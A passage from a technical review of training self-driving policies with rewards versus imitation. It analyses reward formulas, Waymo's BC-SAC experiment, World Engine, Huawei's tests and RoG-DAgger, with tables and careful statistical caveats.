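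Each soft penalty multiplies the reward by a factor between 0 and 1 when the car breaks a rule such as the speed limit. A collision ends the drive, so the car loses the reward for the rest of the route, and T adds a small extra penalty. With small training batches, the policy trained on the older reward got a driving score of 34, and the one trained on the new reward got 21. With batches four times as large, the policy trained on the new reward scored 38, while the one trained on the older reward barely learned to drive and scored 2.

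This reward specifies results and leaves the method to the policy, and it handles two of the three cases well. A stationary car makes no progress, so it earns nothing. In the truck case, suppose that 60% of the route remains and that crossing the solid line halves the reward over 1% of the route. Ignoring discounting, the car loses half a point by crossing and about 60 by colliding. But the reward gives the car no reason to make way for an ambulance. A designer could penalize every second of delay to an emergency vehicle, which is also a result, but would have to think of the case first.

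### Corrections from recordings and from the original policy

A recording of a human driver can correct a reward directly. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten et al., 2025) introduced a second version of the NAVSIM benchmark, which ignores a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, for example by briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle.

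Some developers use these scores to train policies as well as to test them. *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined one such set of training labels and found that the exemption applied in 12,576 of 103,288 scenes, about one in eight. In most of those scenes, the driver had failed the lane-keeping rule. Some of these failures may reflect map errors or poor driving, but they suggest that plain rules conflict with human behaviour fairly often, even in recorded traffic.

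The exemption is also crude because it marks all 16,384 candidate trajectories in a scene as passing. In scenes where it applied to lane keeping, a median of 14,391 candidates had failed the rule before the exemption. It removes a penalty that may be wrong, but it doesn't show which departures from the lane were sensible. It also requires a recording of the scene. *CodeWAM* (2026) notes that it covers the original recorded scenes but not the synthetic continuations, in which the car starts from positions the human driver never reached.

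The penalty for straying from a pre-trained policy π₀ also applies where there are no recordings, but it gives weak protection if the reward is badly wrong. If π₀ gives a dangerous action a probability of 1% and the penalty has strength α = 1, a mistaken reward advantage of 4.6 units raises that probability to 50%. In the ambulance case, the mistaken advantage was about 25 units.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for an idealised imitator that weighs every computable explanation of its data. In a new situation, such an imitator can't rule out simple behaviour that the demonstrators would never show. A policy can therefore earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator, even if the demonstrators would have found its behaviour unacceptable. The simpler the new event and the objective are to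 describe, the less the policy needs to depart from the imitator. More data helps only extremely slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Real cloned policies are far from this ideal, and Rudner and colleagues found that they can be overconfident away from the demonstrations.

In a rare scenario, the mistaken reward determines the action if π₀ is uncertain, but π₀'s guess may determine it if π₀ is confident. Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain. This would address the underlying lack of information, but they don't have a practical version yet.

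### Learning the reward from people

Yang and colleagues point out that fixed rules often miss whether a driver has yielded at the right moment. People can judge this, and a developer can train a reward model on their ratings or on their choices between two trajectories. These judgments have an advantage over demonstrations because a person can compare two simulated responses to an ambulance even if no driver has ever performed either one.

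Raters can help with a rare scenario, such as one involving an ambulance, only if they see examples of it. If a developer draws 100,000 pairs at random from ordinary driving, the expected number from a one-in-a-million scenario is 0.1. The reward model then has to generalise to the same rare scenarios as the policy. To make ratings useful here, developers have to choose or build these scenarios deliberately.

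Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset concentrates on long-tail scenes, and its raters scored up to three trajectories in each. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways a policy could exploit the resulting score during training. The score uses the car's position only at three and five seconds, so the path in between can drift. It also takes the best match among the rated trajectories, so the policy can specialise in whichever is easiest to match. The paper's training reward instead uses the position at every second and combines the trajectories with weights that depend only on the raters' scores. Good ratings of rare scenes are therefore not enough if a policy can exploit the formula that turns them into a reward.

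Some learned or preference-based rewards contain no human judgement. *DriveReward* (2026) trains a model to predict a driving score from images. Reinforcement learning on one of its predictions raised a policy's driving score from 40.2 to 51.4. But this prediction estimates NAVSIM's rule-based score, so even a perfect one would reproduce any fault in the rules.

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, combine human driving with the same kind of score. The first stage of their method trains the policy towards a target probability for each trajectory that is proportional to

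(similarity to the human trajectory)^w₁ × (rule-based score)^w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are weights. The rule-based score is zero for any trajectory that leaves the drivable area. If the map excludes the shoulder, pulling over for an ambulance gets a target probability of zero, even if the recorded driver did exactly that. In this case a demonstration exists, but the formula prevents it from correcting the reward.

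A mistaken reward can also affect which scenarios the policy practises. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a model of surrounding traffic to create difficult situations. The "preferences" in its title rank traffic movements by how little reward the driving policy is likely to earn. If the reward does not penalise the policy for blocking an ambulance, this search will not identify that behaviour as a weakness.

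Knox and colleagues saw no obvious way to evaluate a learned reward without knowing the true objective, though they suggest that their checks could partly evaluate it. In a rare scenario such as an approaching ambulance, a developer could at least test whether the learned reward is higher for pulling over than for blocking the ambulance.

### Collisions and conventions

The three cases differ in how easily a designer can define failure. Hitting a truck is a failure almost anywhere, and a computer can detect it from the vehicles' positions. Making way for an ambulance is partly a convention. The right response depends on local law, the road layout and what other drivers expect, and a car can get it wrong without colliding with anything.

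Where failure is easy to define, a reward can contain information that imitation lacks. Shang and colleagues give the example of emergency braking. A plan that stops two metres short of where the human driver stopped has the same imitation error as one that stops two metres past that point, but only the second might hit the car in front. A collision penalty distinguishes the two plans without more recordings.

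*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that a policy trained on rule-based rewards can handle difficult scenes without a demonstration of each one. The paper describes a planner trained to choose among 16,384 trajectories using only rule-based scores for collisions, road boundaries, progress and similar measures. On a long-tail NAVSIM test, it scored 3.8 points higher than a strong planner that had also learned from human trajectories.

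However, Li and colleagues built their set of trajectories from recorded driving, so each option was already a plausible way to drive. The test also uses nearly the same score as the training reward, so it can't reveal most faults in that score. In the public leaderboard results that Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues report for the benchmark, the planner made the least progress of the eleven listed, despite having few collisions.

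This distinction changes the trade-off in the earlier simple model. There, the reward-trained policy failed in 5% of encounters, so the reward reduced failures in scenarios with a frequency below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ and could prevent up to 95 failures per 100 encounters. If the reward contains almost no information about a convention, the policy might fail in 90% of encounters. The crossover then drops to about 10⁻⁷, and the reward can prevent at most 10 failures per 100 encounters, however rare the scenario is.

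Many scenarios contain both failures that the reward penalizes and failures that it misses. When an ambulance comes up behind a car, the car can learn from a collision penalty not to swerve into a neighboring vehicle, but it has to learn to pull over from a recording, a rater or a rule written for that purpose.

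## What Waymo's driving experiment showed

Lu and colleagues tested BC-SAC, which adds a behavior-cloning term to reinforcement learning with a safety reward, on recorded scenes from San Francisco. BC-SAC reduced failures most in the scenes that a classifier rated hardest, but on a general sample of driving it failed slightly more often than the best imitation method. These results roughly fit the trade-off, but the experiment graded scenes by difficulty rather than by how often they occur, so it tests the claim only indirectly.

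The experiment dates from 2022 and took place entirely in simulation, so its failure rates don't show how often Waymo's current cars fail. By June 2026, those cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The training system has also changed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learning loop in which a simulator and an automated critic of driving quality help refine the driving model.

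### The data and the difficulty classifier

The recordings came from over 100,000 miles of driving by Waymo's fleet. Lu and colleagues cut them into 10-second segments, with 6.4 million for training and 10,000 for a general test. They also report 100,000 hours of driving, but 6.4 million such segments last only about 17,800 hours. They put all the segments from one vehicle on one day in the same set, so no policy was tested on a scene from a drive it had trained on.

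The hard scenes were identified by a classifier described in *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022). Waymo's engineers test a new planner, the software that decides how the car moves, by letting it control the car in simulations of recorded scenes and looking for collisions and near misses that it causes. The classifier learned from 5,600 recorded segments with such an outcome and 80,000 without one. Its input is a numerical summary of two overhead images of the segment, one showing the recording car's path and the other showing the road and everyone else's paths. Because the outcomes came from several planners in different areas, its score depends less on the quirks of any one planner.

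The score ranks segments but isn't a probability of failure, because the classifier was trained on a disproportionate share of failures. Simulated collisions are so rare that Bronstein and colleagues discarded nearly all the uneventful segments, which raised failures to 6.5% of the training examples. The ranking carries over to new policies. An MGAIL policy they trained, which had played no part in building the classifier, collided more often in segments with higher scores.

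Lu and colleagues used the ranking to select the hardest 1%, 10% and 50% of segments:

| Set | Training segments | Test segments |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest 1% | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| Hardest 10% | 400,000 | 19,000 |
| Hardest 50% | 2 million | 66,000 |
| General | 6.4 million | 10,000 |

Waymo's researchers compared four methods: behaviour cloning, MGAIL (imitation in closed loop, without a safety reward), SAC (reinforcement learning with the safety reward alone) and BC-SAC (behaviour cloning combined with SAC). They trained each method three times, changing only the random seed. In each test, the policy drove for ten seconds from the start of a recorded scene. Other road users repeated their recorded movements, so they did not react to the policy. A collision or a departure from the road counted as a failure.

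### Results by difficulty

The best-known results come from the policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. The table shows the percentage of test segments with a failure and the standard deviation over the three seeds. Route progress is the distance covered along the route as a percentage of the expert's, measured on the general set.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General | Route progress |
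|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 ± 0.82 | 3.45 ± 0.72 | 2.71 ± 0.57 | 3.64 ± 0.31 | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21 ± 0.95 | 2.57 ± 0.52 | 2.20 ± 0.52 | 2.45 ± 0.35 | 96.6% |
| SAC | 4.33 ± 0.47 | 4.11 ± 0.63 | 3.66 ± 0.47 | 5.60 ± 0.86 | 71.1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 ± 0.31 | 2.01 ± 0.29 | 1.76 ± 0.20 | 2.81 ± 0.26 | 87.6% |

These rates give the following changes in failures for BC-SAC:

| Compared with | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | General |
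|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGAIL | −38% | −22% | −20% | +15% |
| Cloning | −55% | −42% | −35% | −23% |

Lu and colleagues feature the 38% reduction in Waymo's summary of the work. The pattern holds whether improvement is measured in absolute or relative terms. Compared with MGAIL, BC-SAC has 1.62 fewer failures per 100 segments on the hardest 1%, 0.56 fewer on the hardest 10% and 0.44 fewer on the hardest 50%, but 0.36 more on the general set.

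However, only the first of these four differences stands out clearly from the variation between seeds. It is about 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of chance variation in such a difference, while the others are between 1.4 and 1.6 times theirs. Three seeds are too few to estimate that variation well. The hardest test set is also small, with 1,200 segments, so the two rates correspond to about 31 failures for BC-SAC and 51 for MGAIL.

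The policies trained on all 6.4 million segments provide firmer evidence. On the hardest 1% of segments, BC-SAC failed 3.72% of the time and MGAIL 7.28%, a reduction of 49% and a difference of more than five standard errors. The reductions were 32% on the hardest 10% and 22% on the hardest 50%. On the general set, BC-SAC failed 35% more often than MGAIL (3.35% against 2.48%), a difference also well outside the usual variation between seeds. BC-SAC's advantage therefore seems to reverse somewhere between hard scenes and average ones.

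The crossover is clearer with SAC, which doesn't imitate. After training on all the data, SAC failed less often than MGAIL on the hardest 1% (5.29% against 7.28%) but more often on the general set (6.66% against 2.48%). When trained on the hardest 10%, SAC failed only 18% more often on the hardest 1% than on the hardest 50%, while cloning's failure rate more than doubled. If demonstrations also cover harder scenes less well, this fits the idea that a reward's guidance weakens more slowly than imitation's.

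BC-SAC's lower route progress complicates the comparison, because a car that covers less ground in ten seconds meets fewer hazards and has more time to react to them. But SAC drove even more slowly and failed more often, so slow driving alone was not enough to keep failures low. When trained on all the data, BC-SAC averaged 95.3% of the expert's progress, against 99.6% for MGAIL, and its advantage on the hardest scenes was larger than before. BC-SAC's progress varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 8.6 percentage points. Lu and colleagues do not report route progress for the hard sets, where caution would matter most.

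The practical effect of these results depends on how common each kind of scene is. The hardest 1% make up 10,000 of every million segments, so BC-SAC's advantage there, after training on the hardest 10%, would prevent about 160 failures per million segments. The increase on the general set, if it is real, would add about 3,600. A scraped mirror and a fatal crash both count as one failure, so these totals aren't enough to tell which policy is safer.

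### Training on a tenth of the data

The trade-off is about the amount of data, which Lu and colleagues varied only by changing the difficulty cut-off for training. The closest they came to a test of quantity was to train on the hardest 1% of segments instead of the hardest 10%, or 40,000 instead of 400,000. The failure rates changed as follows:

| Method | General test set | Change | Hardest 1% test set | Change |
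|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 3.64% → 6.85% | +88% | 5.79% → 7.66% | +32% |
| MGAIL | 2.45% → 3.79% | +55% | 4.21% → 4.24% | +1% |
| BC-SAC | 2.81% → 3.38% | +20% | 2.59% → 3.61% | +39% |
| SAC | 5.60% → 5.98% | +7% | 4.33% → 4.15% | −4% |

As the trade-off predicts, the methods that depend most on demonstrations worsened the most on the general set, and BC-SAC went from performing worse than MGAIL to performing better. On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC still failed less often than MGAIL, but the gap shrank from 1.62 percentage points to 0.63.

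That second result doesn't clearly count against the trade-off, because the smaller training set didn't make hard scenes any scarcer. It contains only the hardest 40,000 of the larger set's 400,000 segments, so examples of ordinary driving became scarce while hard scenes went from a tenth of the data to all of it. The reward's advantage grew for ordinary scenes, whose share of the data fell, and shrank for hard scenes, whose share rose.

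Unfortunately, both leads are small compared with the variation between seeds. After training on the hardest 1%, BC-SAC's lead over MGAIL is 0.41 points on the general set, with a standard error of about 0.38, and 0.63 points on the hardest 1%, with a standard error of about 0.74. Either could easily be chance. The contrast is clearer if we include the policies trained on everything:

| Training data | BC-SAC's lead on the hardest 1% | BC-SAC's lead on the general set |
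|---|---|---|
| All segments | 3.56 points | −0.87 points |
| Hardest 10% | 1.62 points | −0.36 points |
| Hardest 1% | 0.63 points | 0.41 points |

Each lead changes by nearly three standard errors from the first row to the last, so chance is a less likely explanation. But the number of hard recordings stays about the same throughout, and only their share changes. The first column therefore suggests that a reward helps more with scenes that make up a small share of the training data, which isn't quite the same as scenes with few recordings.

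Bronstein and colleagues' curriculum study helps separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its mix. They trained MGAIL policies with ten seeds each. A policy trained on a random 10% of about 5 million segments failed about as often as one trained on all of them (3.28% against 3.33%, counting departures from the planned route as failures). A policy trained on the easiest 10% had nearly three times the collision rate of the one trained on a random 10%. Training on the hardest 1% instead of the hardest 10% raised the failure rate from 3.10% to 3.66%, a clear difference with ten seeds. MGAIL's decline in Lu and colleagues' experiment is therefore probably real, but the loss of ordinary scenes may explain more of it than the smaller number of segments.

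### The kinds of failure

Lu and colleagues also examined 40 BC-SAC failures and 40 MGAIL failures from the hardest 1% and 10% of test scenes. MGAIL failed more often overall, so the counts alone understate its problems. The last two columns scale the counts to each method's failure rate on the hardest 1%, on the rough assumption that the same proportions hold there.

| Kind of failure | BC-SAC, of 40 | MGAIL, of 40 | BC-SAC, per 1,000 segments | MGAIL, per 1,000 segments |
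|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips something at its side while moving | 8 | 16 | 5.2 | 16.8 |
| Drives into another vehicle | 7 | 8 | 4.5 | 8.4 |
| Leaves the road | 2 | 8 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| Runs a red light and collides | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Enters a lane wrongly and collides | 7 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Is hit after departing from the recording | 15 | 6 | 9.7 | 6.3 |

The largest reductions are in clipping and leaving the road, which the safety reward penalises directly. In one scene, a pedestrian gets out of a double-parked car, and the MGAIL policy hits the pedestrian while BC-SAC leaves enough room. Lu and colleagues suggest that MGAIL isn't sensitive to such contacts because the rest of its driving looks realistic. As in the emergency-braking example, BC-SAC's advantage here comes from what the reward measures, so it could exist regardless of the number of recordings.

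BC-SAC did worse at choosing and entering lanes, with seven failures against none. With only 40 failures per method, this gap is suggestive at best, but one would expect such a weakness. The safety reward covers collisions but has no term for lanes, so proper merging has to come mainly from imitation.

### Road users who do not react

BC-SAC's most common failure (15 of 40 cases) was being hit by another road user after its driving diverged from the recording. Log replay partly causes these collisions. *V-Max* (Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical case, in which the policy drives more slowly than the expert did, and the recorded car behind continues at its original speed and hits it. A real driver would usually brake. BC-SAC made less progress than MGAIL, so it was probably more exposed to this problem.

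Leaving out all such collisions increases BC-SAC's reduction on the hardest 1% from 38% to about 55%. If the same proportions held on the general set, where nobody examined the failures, BC-SAC would fail about 16% less often than MGAIL instead of 15% more often. Log replay could therefore explain the reversal. However, leaving out every such collision overcorrects, because some real drivers would also hit a car that slowed down without reason.

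Waymo's other studies give some idea of how much it matters whether other road users can react to the policy. In the earlier study of MGAIL in San Francisco, Bronstein and colleagues tested policies in crowded scenes, on routes the expert hadn't taken. When they replaced the eight most relevant road users with simulated ones that could react, the best policy's collision rate fell from 14.1% to 7.3%, and a cloned policy's fell from 32.3% to 17.2%. In the curriculum study, where policies followed the expert's own route, Bronstein and colleagues found almost no change in collisions, even though the scenes with reactive traffic were busier. Replayed traffic distorts the results more the further a policy departs from the recording, and training with a reward encourages departures.

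Lu and colleagues knew about this limitation. They kept segments to ten seconds to limit the drift, expected the imitation term to hold the car near its recorded path, and proposed reactive traffic as future work. Simulation has since become much more flexible. The Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026) can start from a real event and generate camera and lidar images of what happens next, such as the car evading a vehicle going the wrong way.

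### Difficulty as a stand-in for rarity

The hardest 1% of scenes may not be rare in the sense the trade-off requires, since the training data contain 40,000 such segments. In the simple model of the trade-off, a reward with a 5% failure rate stops being useful once a scenario has about three recorded examples. If the hardest 1% were a single type of scenario, the reward should have been useless for them.

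The set mixes many types of scenario, and some may appear only once or twice. Difficulty and rarity also partly overlap. In a random sample of Waymo's data, Bronstein and colleagues estimated that the car was the only moving road user in half of the segments, and that in another quarter the others might be too far away to affect it. Scenes with close interaction are therefore a minority, and difficult interactions are rarer still. But a busy unprotected left turn is common and would also get a high score. Since Lu and colleagues didn't count how often each type occurred, we can't tell whether the reward helped most with the scarce types or with the common but difficult ones.

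The general test set may also have a different mix of scenes from the pool that the hard sets were drawn from. It has 10,000 segments and the hardest 50% has 66,000, so the hard sets cannot be subsets of it. If the mix were the same, half of the general set would resemble the hardest 50%. BC-SAC's failure rates of 2.81% on the general set and 1.76% on the hardest 50% would then imply a rate of 3.86% on the easier half, more than twice the rate on the harder half.

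Among the policies trained on all the data, cloning and MGAIL did better on the general set than on the hardest 50%, and only the two methods with a reward did worse. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because a harder general set would have raised every method's failure rate. Training with the reward seems to cause failures in ordinary scenes, and one possible cause is slow driving in front of replayed traffic.

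Most importantly, no run changed the frequency of one type of scenario while keeping the rest of the data fixed. Every change Lu and colleagues made to the training data altered the number of segments, their difficulty and the mix of scenarios at once. They could instead have removed most of the cut-ins, for example, and measured how the reward's value for cut-ins changed.

### Later tests of the same method

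Outside Waymo, Charraut and colleagues reimplemented BC-SAC on the company's public motion dataset, also with log replay. It collided in 2.16% of scenes, 84% less often than the cloned policy, which collided in 13.14%. But the cloned policy was not at fault in two-thirds of its collisions, and counting only at-fault collisions lowers the reduction to 67%. They also did little to tune the cloned policy, so the true gap may be smaller.

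Charraut and colleagues' SAC policy did slightly better than BC-SAC, with collisions in 1.74% of scenes, whereas SAC did much worse in Lu and colleagues' experiment. The reward probably explains part of the difference. Charraut and colleagues' SAC policy covered 79% of the expert's distance when the reward only penalised safety failures, but 165% once they added terms for making progress and keeping to the route. Waymo's main experiment used neither term. However, Charraut and colleagues tuned SAC more than the other methods. They also report only averages over all scenes, so their results don't show whether imitation helps in particular kinds of scenes.

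Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, compared cloning with a version of Waymo's method on nuPlan, a benchmark scored out of 100, using the same network for both:

| Test set | Traffic | Cloning | Imitation with reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Replayed | 30.4 | 77.2 | 46.8 |
| Regular | Reactive | 33.0 | 77.2 | 44.2 |
| Hard | Replayed | 17.1 | 66.1 | 49.0 |
| Hard | Reactive | 19.5 | 65.4 | 45.9 |

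The gain over cloning remains when other cars react, which eases the concern that it depends on log replay, where other cars repeat their recorded movements. But the gain is almost the same on hard scenes as on regular ones, and it is a smaller share of the points that cloning missed on the hard scenes. This is a poor test of whether the reward's value grows with difficulty, because the cloned policy was so weak that nearly any closed-loop training might have improved it on both kinds of scene.

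Canevaro and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for their own policy, which is rewarded for staying close to the recorded driver and penalized for colliding, leaving the road or straying too far. It kept its performance with much less data and held up better than Diffusion Planner, a strong imitation method. They suggest this would be valuable for rare scenarios, but they shrank the whole dataset, so ordinary scenes became scarcer along with unusual ones.

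## Separating the reward from practice and from the choice of scenarios

A policy trained with a reward in simulated cut-ins also practises in closed loop and spends more of its training on cut-ins. The reward, the closed-loop practice or the extra cut-ins could each explain why it later handles cut-ins better. Lu and colleagues' comparison of BC-SAC with MGAIL partly isolated the reward. *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further by starting from one imitation policy and varying the scenes and the kind of practice it gets afterwards.

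### How World Engine builds its practice scenes

World Engine works in four stages. It begins with a camera-based policy trained by imitation on about 50,000 nuPlan scenes, half of a standard training set. The policy plans a trajectory for each scene, and a simple simulator carries out the plan in log replay. A scene counts as long-tail if the car hits something or leaves the road. This search found 5,340 long-tail scenes, about one in ten. "Rare" here therefore means that the policy fails, which is closer to difficulty than to low frequency.

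The second stage rebuilds these scenes with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs fitted to the recorded images and laser measurements. A computer can then draw the scene from positions the cameras never reached and move each vehicle separately. A camera-based policy needs these new images when it swerves off the recorded path, because the recording has none from there.

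In the third stage, a model of traffic behaviour creates variations. It can shift the destinations of nearby road users by up to a metre, which keeps the original conflict but changes its details. It can also give one of the car's nearest neighbours a destination within a metre or two of the car's own, which tends to produce a cut-in. The system discards variations in which a collision is unavoidable or a vehicle leaves the road.

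The last stage is reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the original policy. The reward is

collision gate × road gate × (5 × progress + 5 × time margin + 2 × comfort) / 12

The collision gate is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object and 0 if it hits a moving road user. The road gate is 1 if every corner of the car stays in the drivable area and 0 otherwise. Progress runs from 0 to 1. The time margin is 1 if the car would stay more than a second from any collision at current speeds, and comfort is 1 if acceleration and steering stay within set limits. A car that stands still safely scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12, or about 0.58, the same as a car that makes full progress smoothly but comes within a second of a collision.

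### Seven versions of one policy

Li and colleagues tested the resulting policies on 288 scenes from a separate test set in which baseline models often fail. In the closed-loop test, the policy drove for four seconds among vehicles that followed a simple car-following rule, and it succeeded if it avoided collisions and stayed on the road. The plan scores in the table are open-loop scores, which rate a single planned trajectory with almost the same formula as the reward, multiplied by 100. The driving score applies that formula to the closed-loop drive.

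| Training after imitation | Plan score, common scenes | Plan score, rare scenes | Success, rare scenes | Progress, rare scenes | Driving score, rare scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 47.1 | 73.7% | 46.7 | 61.0 |
| Supervised, rare logs | 87.5 | 52.6 | 74.5% | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| Reward, common logs | 87.7 | 49.4 | 69.6% | 51.0 | 60.2 |
| Reward, rare logs | 88.5 | 59.2 | 73.4% | 51.9 | 62.8 |
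| Reward, rare synthetic replays | 82.6 | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 | 63.2 |
| Reward, rare reactive rollouts | 88.5 | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| Reward, full system | 89.0 | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 | 70.1 |

The policy trained with a reward on common logs planned better in common scenes and made more progress in rare ones, but its success rate in rare scenes fell by four percentage points. That is about 12 more failures in 288 scenes, which could be due to chance. Still, nothing suggests that what the policy learned from the reward in ordinary traffic carried over to dangerous scenes. Perhaps it learned to keep moving forward, because in ordinary traffic this usually earns more reward and seldom ends in a crash.

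The two versions trained on rare logs come closest to isolating the reward, since they used the same kind of scene with different training signals. Training with the reward produced a clearly higher plan score than supervised fine-tuning (59.2 against 52.6) but did not raise the closed-loop success rate (73.4% against 74.5%). Some of the planning gain was expected, because the policy trained on nearly the same formula that the test used. A better plan from a recorded position also does not guarantee better closed-loop driving.

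However, supervised fine-tuning was not a fair test of what demonstrations can do. The rare scenes came from data that the base policy had already imitated, so the extra training added no new demonstrations.

Training on synthetic replays (log replay inside the reconstructed scenes) raised success to 87.2%, but the policy's progress fell to about 30% below the base policy's, and its plan score in common scenes also dropped. The success test lasts four seconds and counts only collisions and road departures, so a policy can succeed by making little progress. The driving score, which includes progress, rose only from 61.0 to 63.2.

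When other road users could react during practice, the policy made the most progress of the seven versions and its driving score reached 67.3, but its success rate was only 78.0%. Adding the varied traffic gave the full system the highest success rate and driving score. It failed in about 32 of the 288 scenes, compared with about 76 for the base policy.

The gap between the base policy and the full system is nearly five times the standard error expected with 288 scenes. The full system's lead over the replay version is 1.7 points of success, which could easily be due to chance. The table also doesn't show how much results vary across repeated training runs, so the ranking of the versions between the base policy and the full system is less certain than it looks.

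Switching from fixed rare logs to the full system's practice scenes, with rewards used in both cases, raised success from 73.4% to 88.9%. This is good evidence that a reward needs suitable scenes. It doesn't show how much the same scenes would have helped without a reward, because every version that trained on reconstructed scenes also used a reward.

SimScale (2025), a sister project from OpenDriveLab, comes closer to that comparison. It used the same simulated data either with demonstrations from a "pseudo-expert" that stands in for a human driver or with rewards only. For one model, the demonstrations raised a benchmark score by 7.8 points and the rewards raised it by 8.6. For a second model, the gains were 5.8 and 6.1. The rewards did slightly better both times, but either signal gave most of the improvement once the policy had the simulated scenes.

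### More recordings, or better-chosen practice?

A fleet operator could also just collect more data. To test this, Li and colleagues trained imitation policies on 12,000 to 103,000 scenes. Performance improved steadily in common scenes but levelled off in rare ones, similar to the diminishing returns in other driving scaling studies. World Engine's post-training, starting from the policy trained on 50,000 scenes, produced better results than imitation on more than twice as much data.

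The paper's claim that post-training is worth about ten times as much pre-training data is an extrapolation, because ten times 50,000 scenes is 500,000, nearly five times the largest set in the study. When a curve is levelling off, a small change in its fitted shape can change such an estimate a lot. The paper's text gives a factor of about 10, but one of its captions and Li and colleagues' project page give 14.

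The study also compares selected practice with unselected recordings. Recordings chosen to resemble the failures might do better, as they did for the poorly handled merges in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

Simulation takes millions of hours of GPU time, much of it for reconstructing scenes, according to *World Modeling for Physical AI*, a post by kashyap7x, one of World Engine's authors. The post describes imitation as still the main way to improve the policy, and the changes from the reward stage as relatively small. One reason these changes are small is that the reconstructions typically extend only a few metres around the car, which keeps the practice drives short.

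### Huawei's production tests

Huawei applied the same four stages to its driver-assistance system, which runs on more than a million vehicles. The base policy had learned from about 80,000 hours of driving. For post-training, the engineers mixed one million clips from World Engine with five million clips of common driving. They then ran the policy on the car's own computer in simulations of about 20 seconds each:

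| Test cases | Event | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 643 rare cut-ins | Collision with the vehicle cutting in | −45.5% |
| 643 rare cut-ins | Dangerously short time to collision | −13.4% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collision at an intersection | −24.1% |
| 1,206 rare interactions | Collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | −15.8% |
| 10,986 common cases | Collision with a moving road user | −13.2% |
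| 10,986 common cases | Collision with a stationary object | −20.0% |

The largest reduction was in rare cut-ins, which fits the trade-off, but the other results fit it less well. Collisions with stationary objects in common cases fell by more than collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare ones. The reliability of the 45.5% figure depends on how many collisions it is based on, since a fall from 11 to 6 and a fall from 110 to 60 would both produce it.

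These tests are still valuable because the base policy was already strong. Additional training on rare scenes didn't make ordinary driving worse, at least by these measures. But the engineers changed the scenes, the practice and the reward together, so the results support the whole method, and we can't tell from them how much the reward contributed.

Huawei also tested both policies over about 200 km of roads in Shanghai. The safety driver had to intervene once with the base policy, when another car started to merge into the test car's lane and the policy tried to accelerate. The post-trained policy needed no interventions and slowed smoothly for a similar cut-in.

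This is encouraging evidence that the policy works in a real car, but we can learn very little about safety from a 200 km test. If both policies needed an intervention every 200 km on average, each would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without one. After zero interventions in 200 km, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is one every 67 km. To show with the same confidence that a policy needs fewer than one intervention per 10,000 km, Huawei would have to drive about 30,000 km without any.

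### A teacher for the policy's own mistakes

The obvious alternative to a reward is to supply the missing demonstrations, as DAgger does by querying an expert. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) refined this method for SimLingo, a camera-based driving policy built on a language model. SimLingo had learned in CARLA from PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that reads the exact positions of other road users from the simulator.

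Collisions accounted for about 80% of SimLingo's failed routes on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes. Its training data contained few near-collisions, but the policy often encountered them when it drove by itself. This is covariate shift again, in states that a competent teacher rarely enters.

Having PDM-Lite label those states would not reliably fix the problem. Zhong and colleagues simulated the plans it proposed shortly before collisions and found that about 30% would still end in a crash. PDM-Lite follows a fixed route and reacts to danger mainly by braking, even when the car is too close to stop. A teacher that drives almost perfectly can therefore still give poor advice in situations it would have avoided.

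They made three changes:

- If braking won't be enough, the teacher also considers shifting sideways. Inside junctions, it can keep moving at a quarter or half of its current speed. It accepts only plans that avoid a collision and stay in permitted lanes in a short simulation.
- The teacher takes over near the point of no return, when braking alone no longer works but another plan still does. This lets the policy get into trouble while leaving a way out to learn from.
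- The teacher plans using only the road users that the policy's camera can see. Otherwise it might brake for a hidden car, and the policy would learn to brake for no visible reason.

The team collected about 51,000 new samples and combined them with some of the original data for supervised fine-tuning. The benchmark's driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions, and success means finishing a route in time without any violations.

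| Version | Driving score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| SimLingo before fine-tuning | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| Ordinary DAgger with PDM-Lite | 87.9 | 66.7% |
| RoG-DAgger without the wider choice of plans | 88.7 | 68.9% |
| RoG-DAgger without the takeover timing | 88.7 | 69.9% |
| RoG-DAgger without the matched field of view | 89.0 | 69.9% |
| RoG-DAgger with samples from after the takeover only | 88.1 | 68.0% |
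| Full RoG-DAgger | 90.3 | 73.5% |

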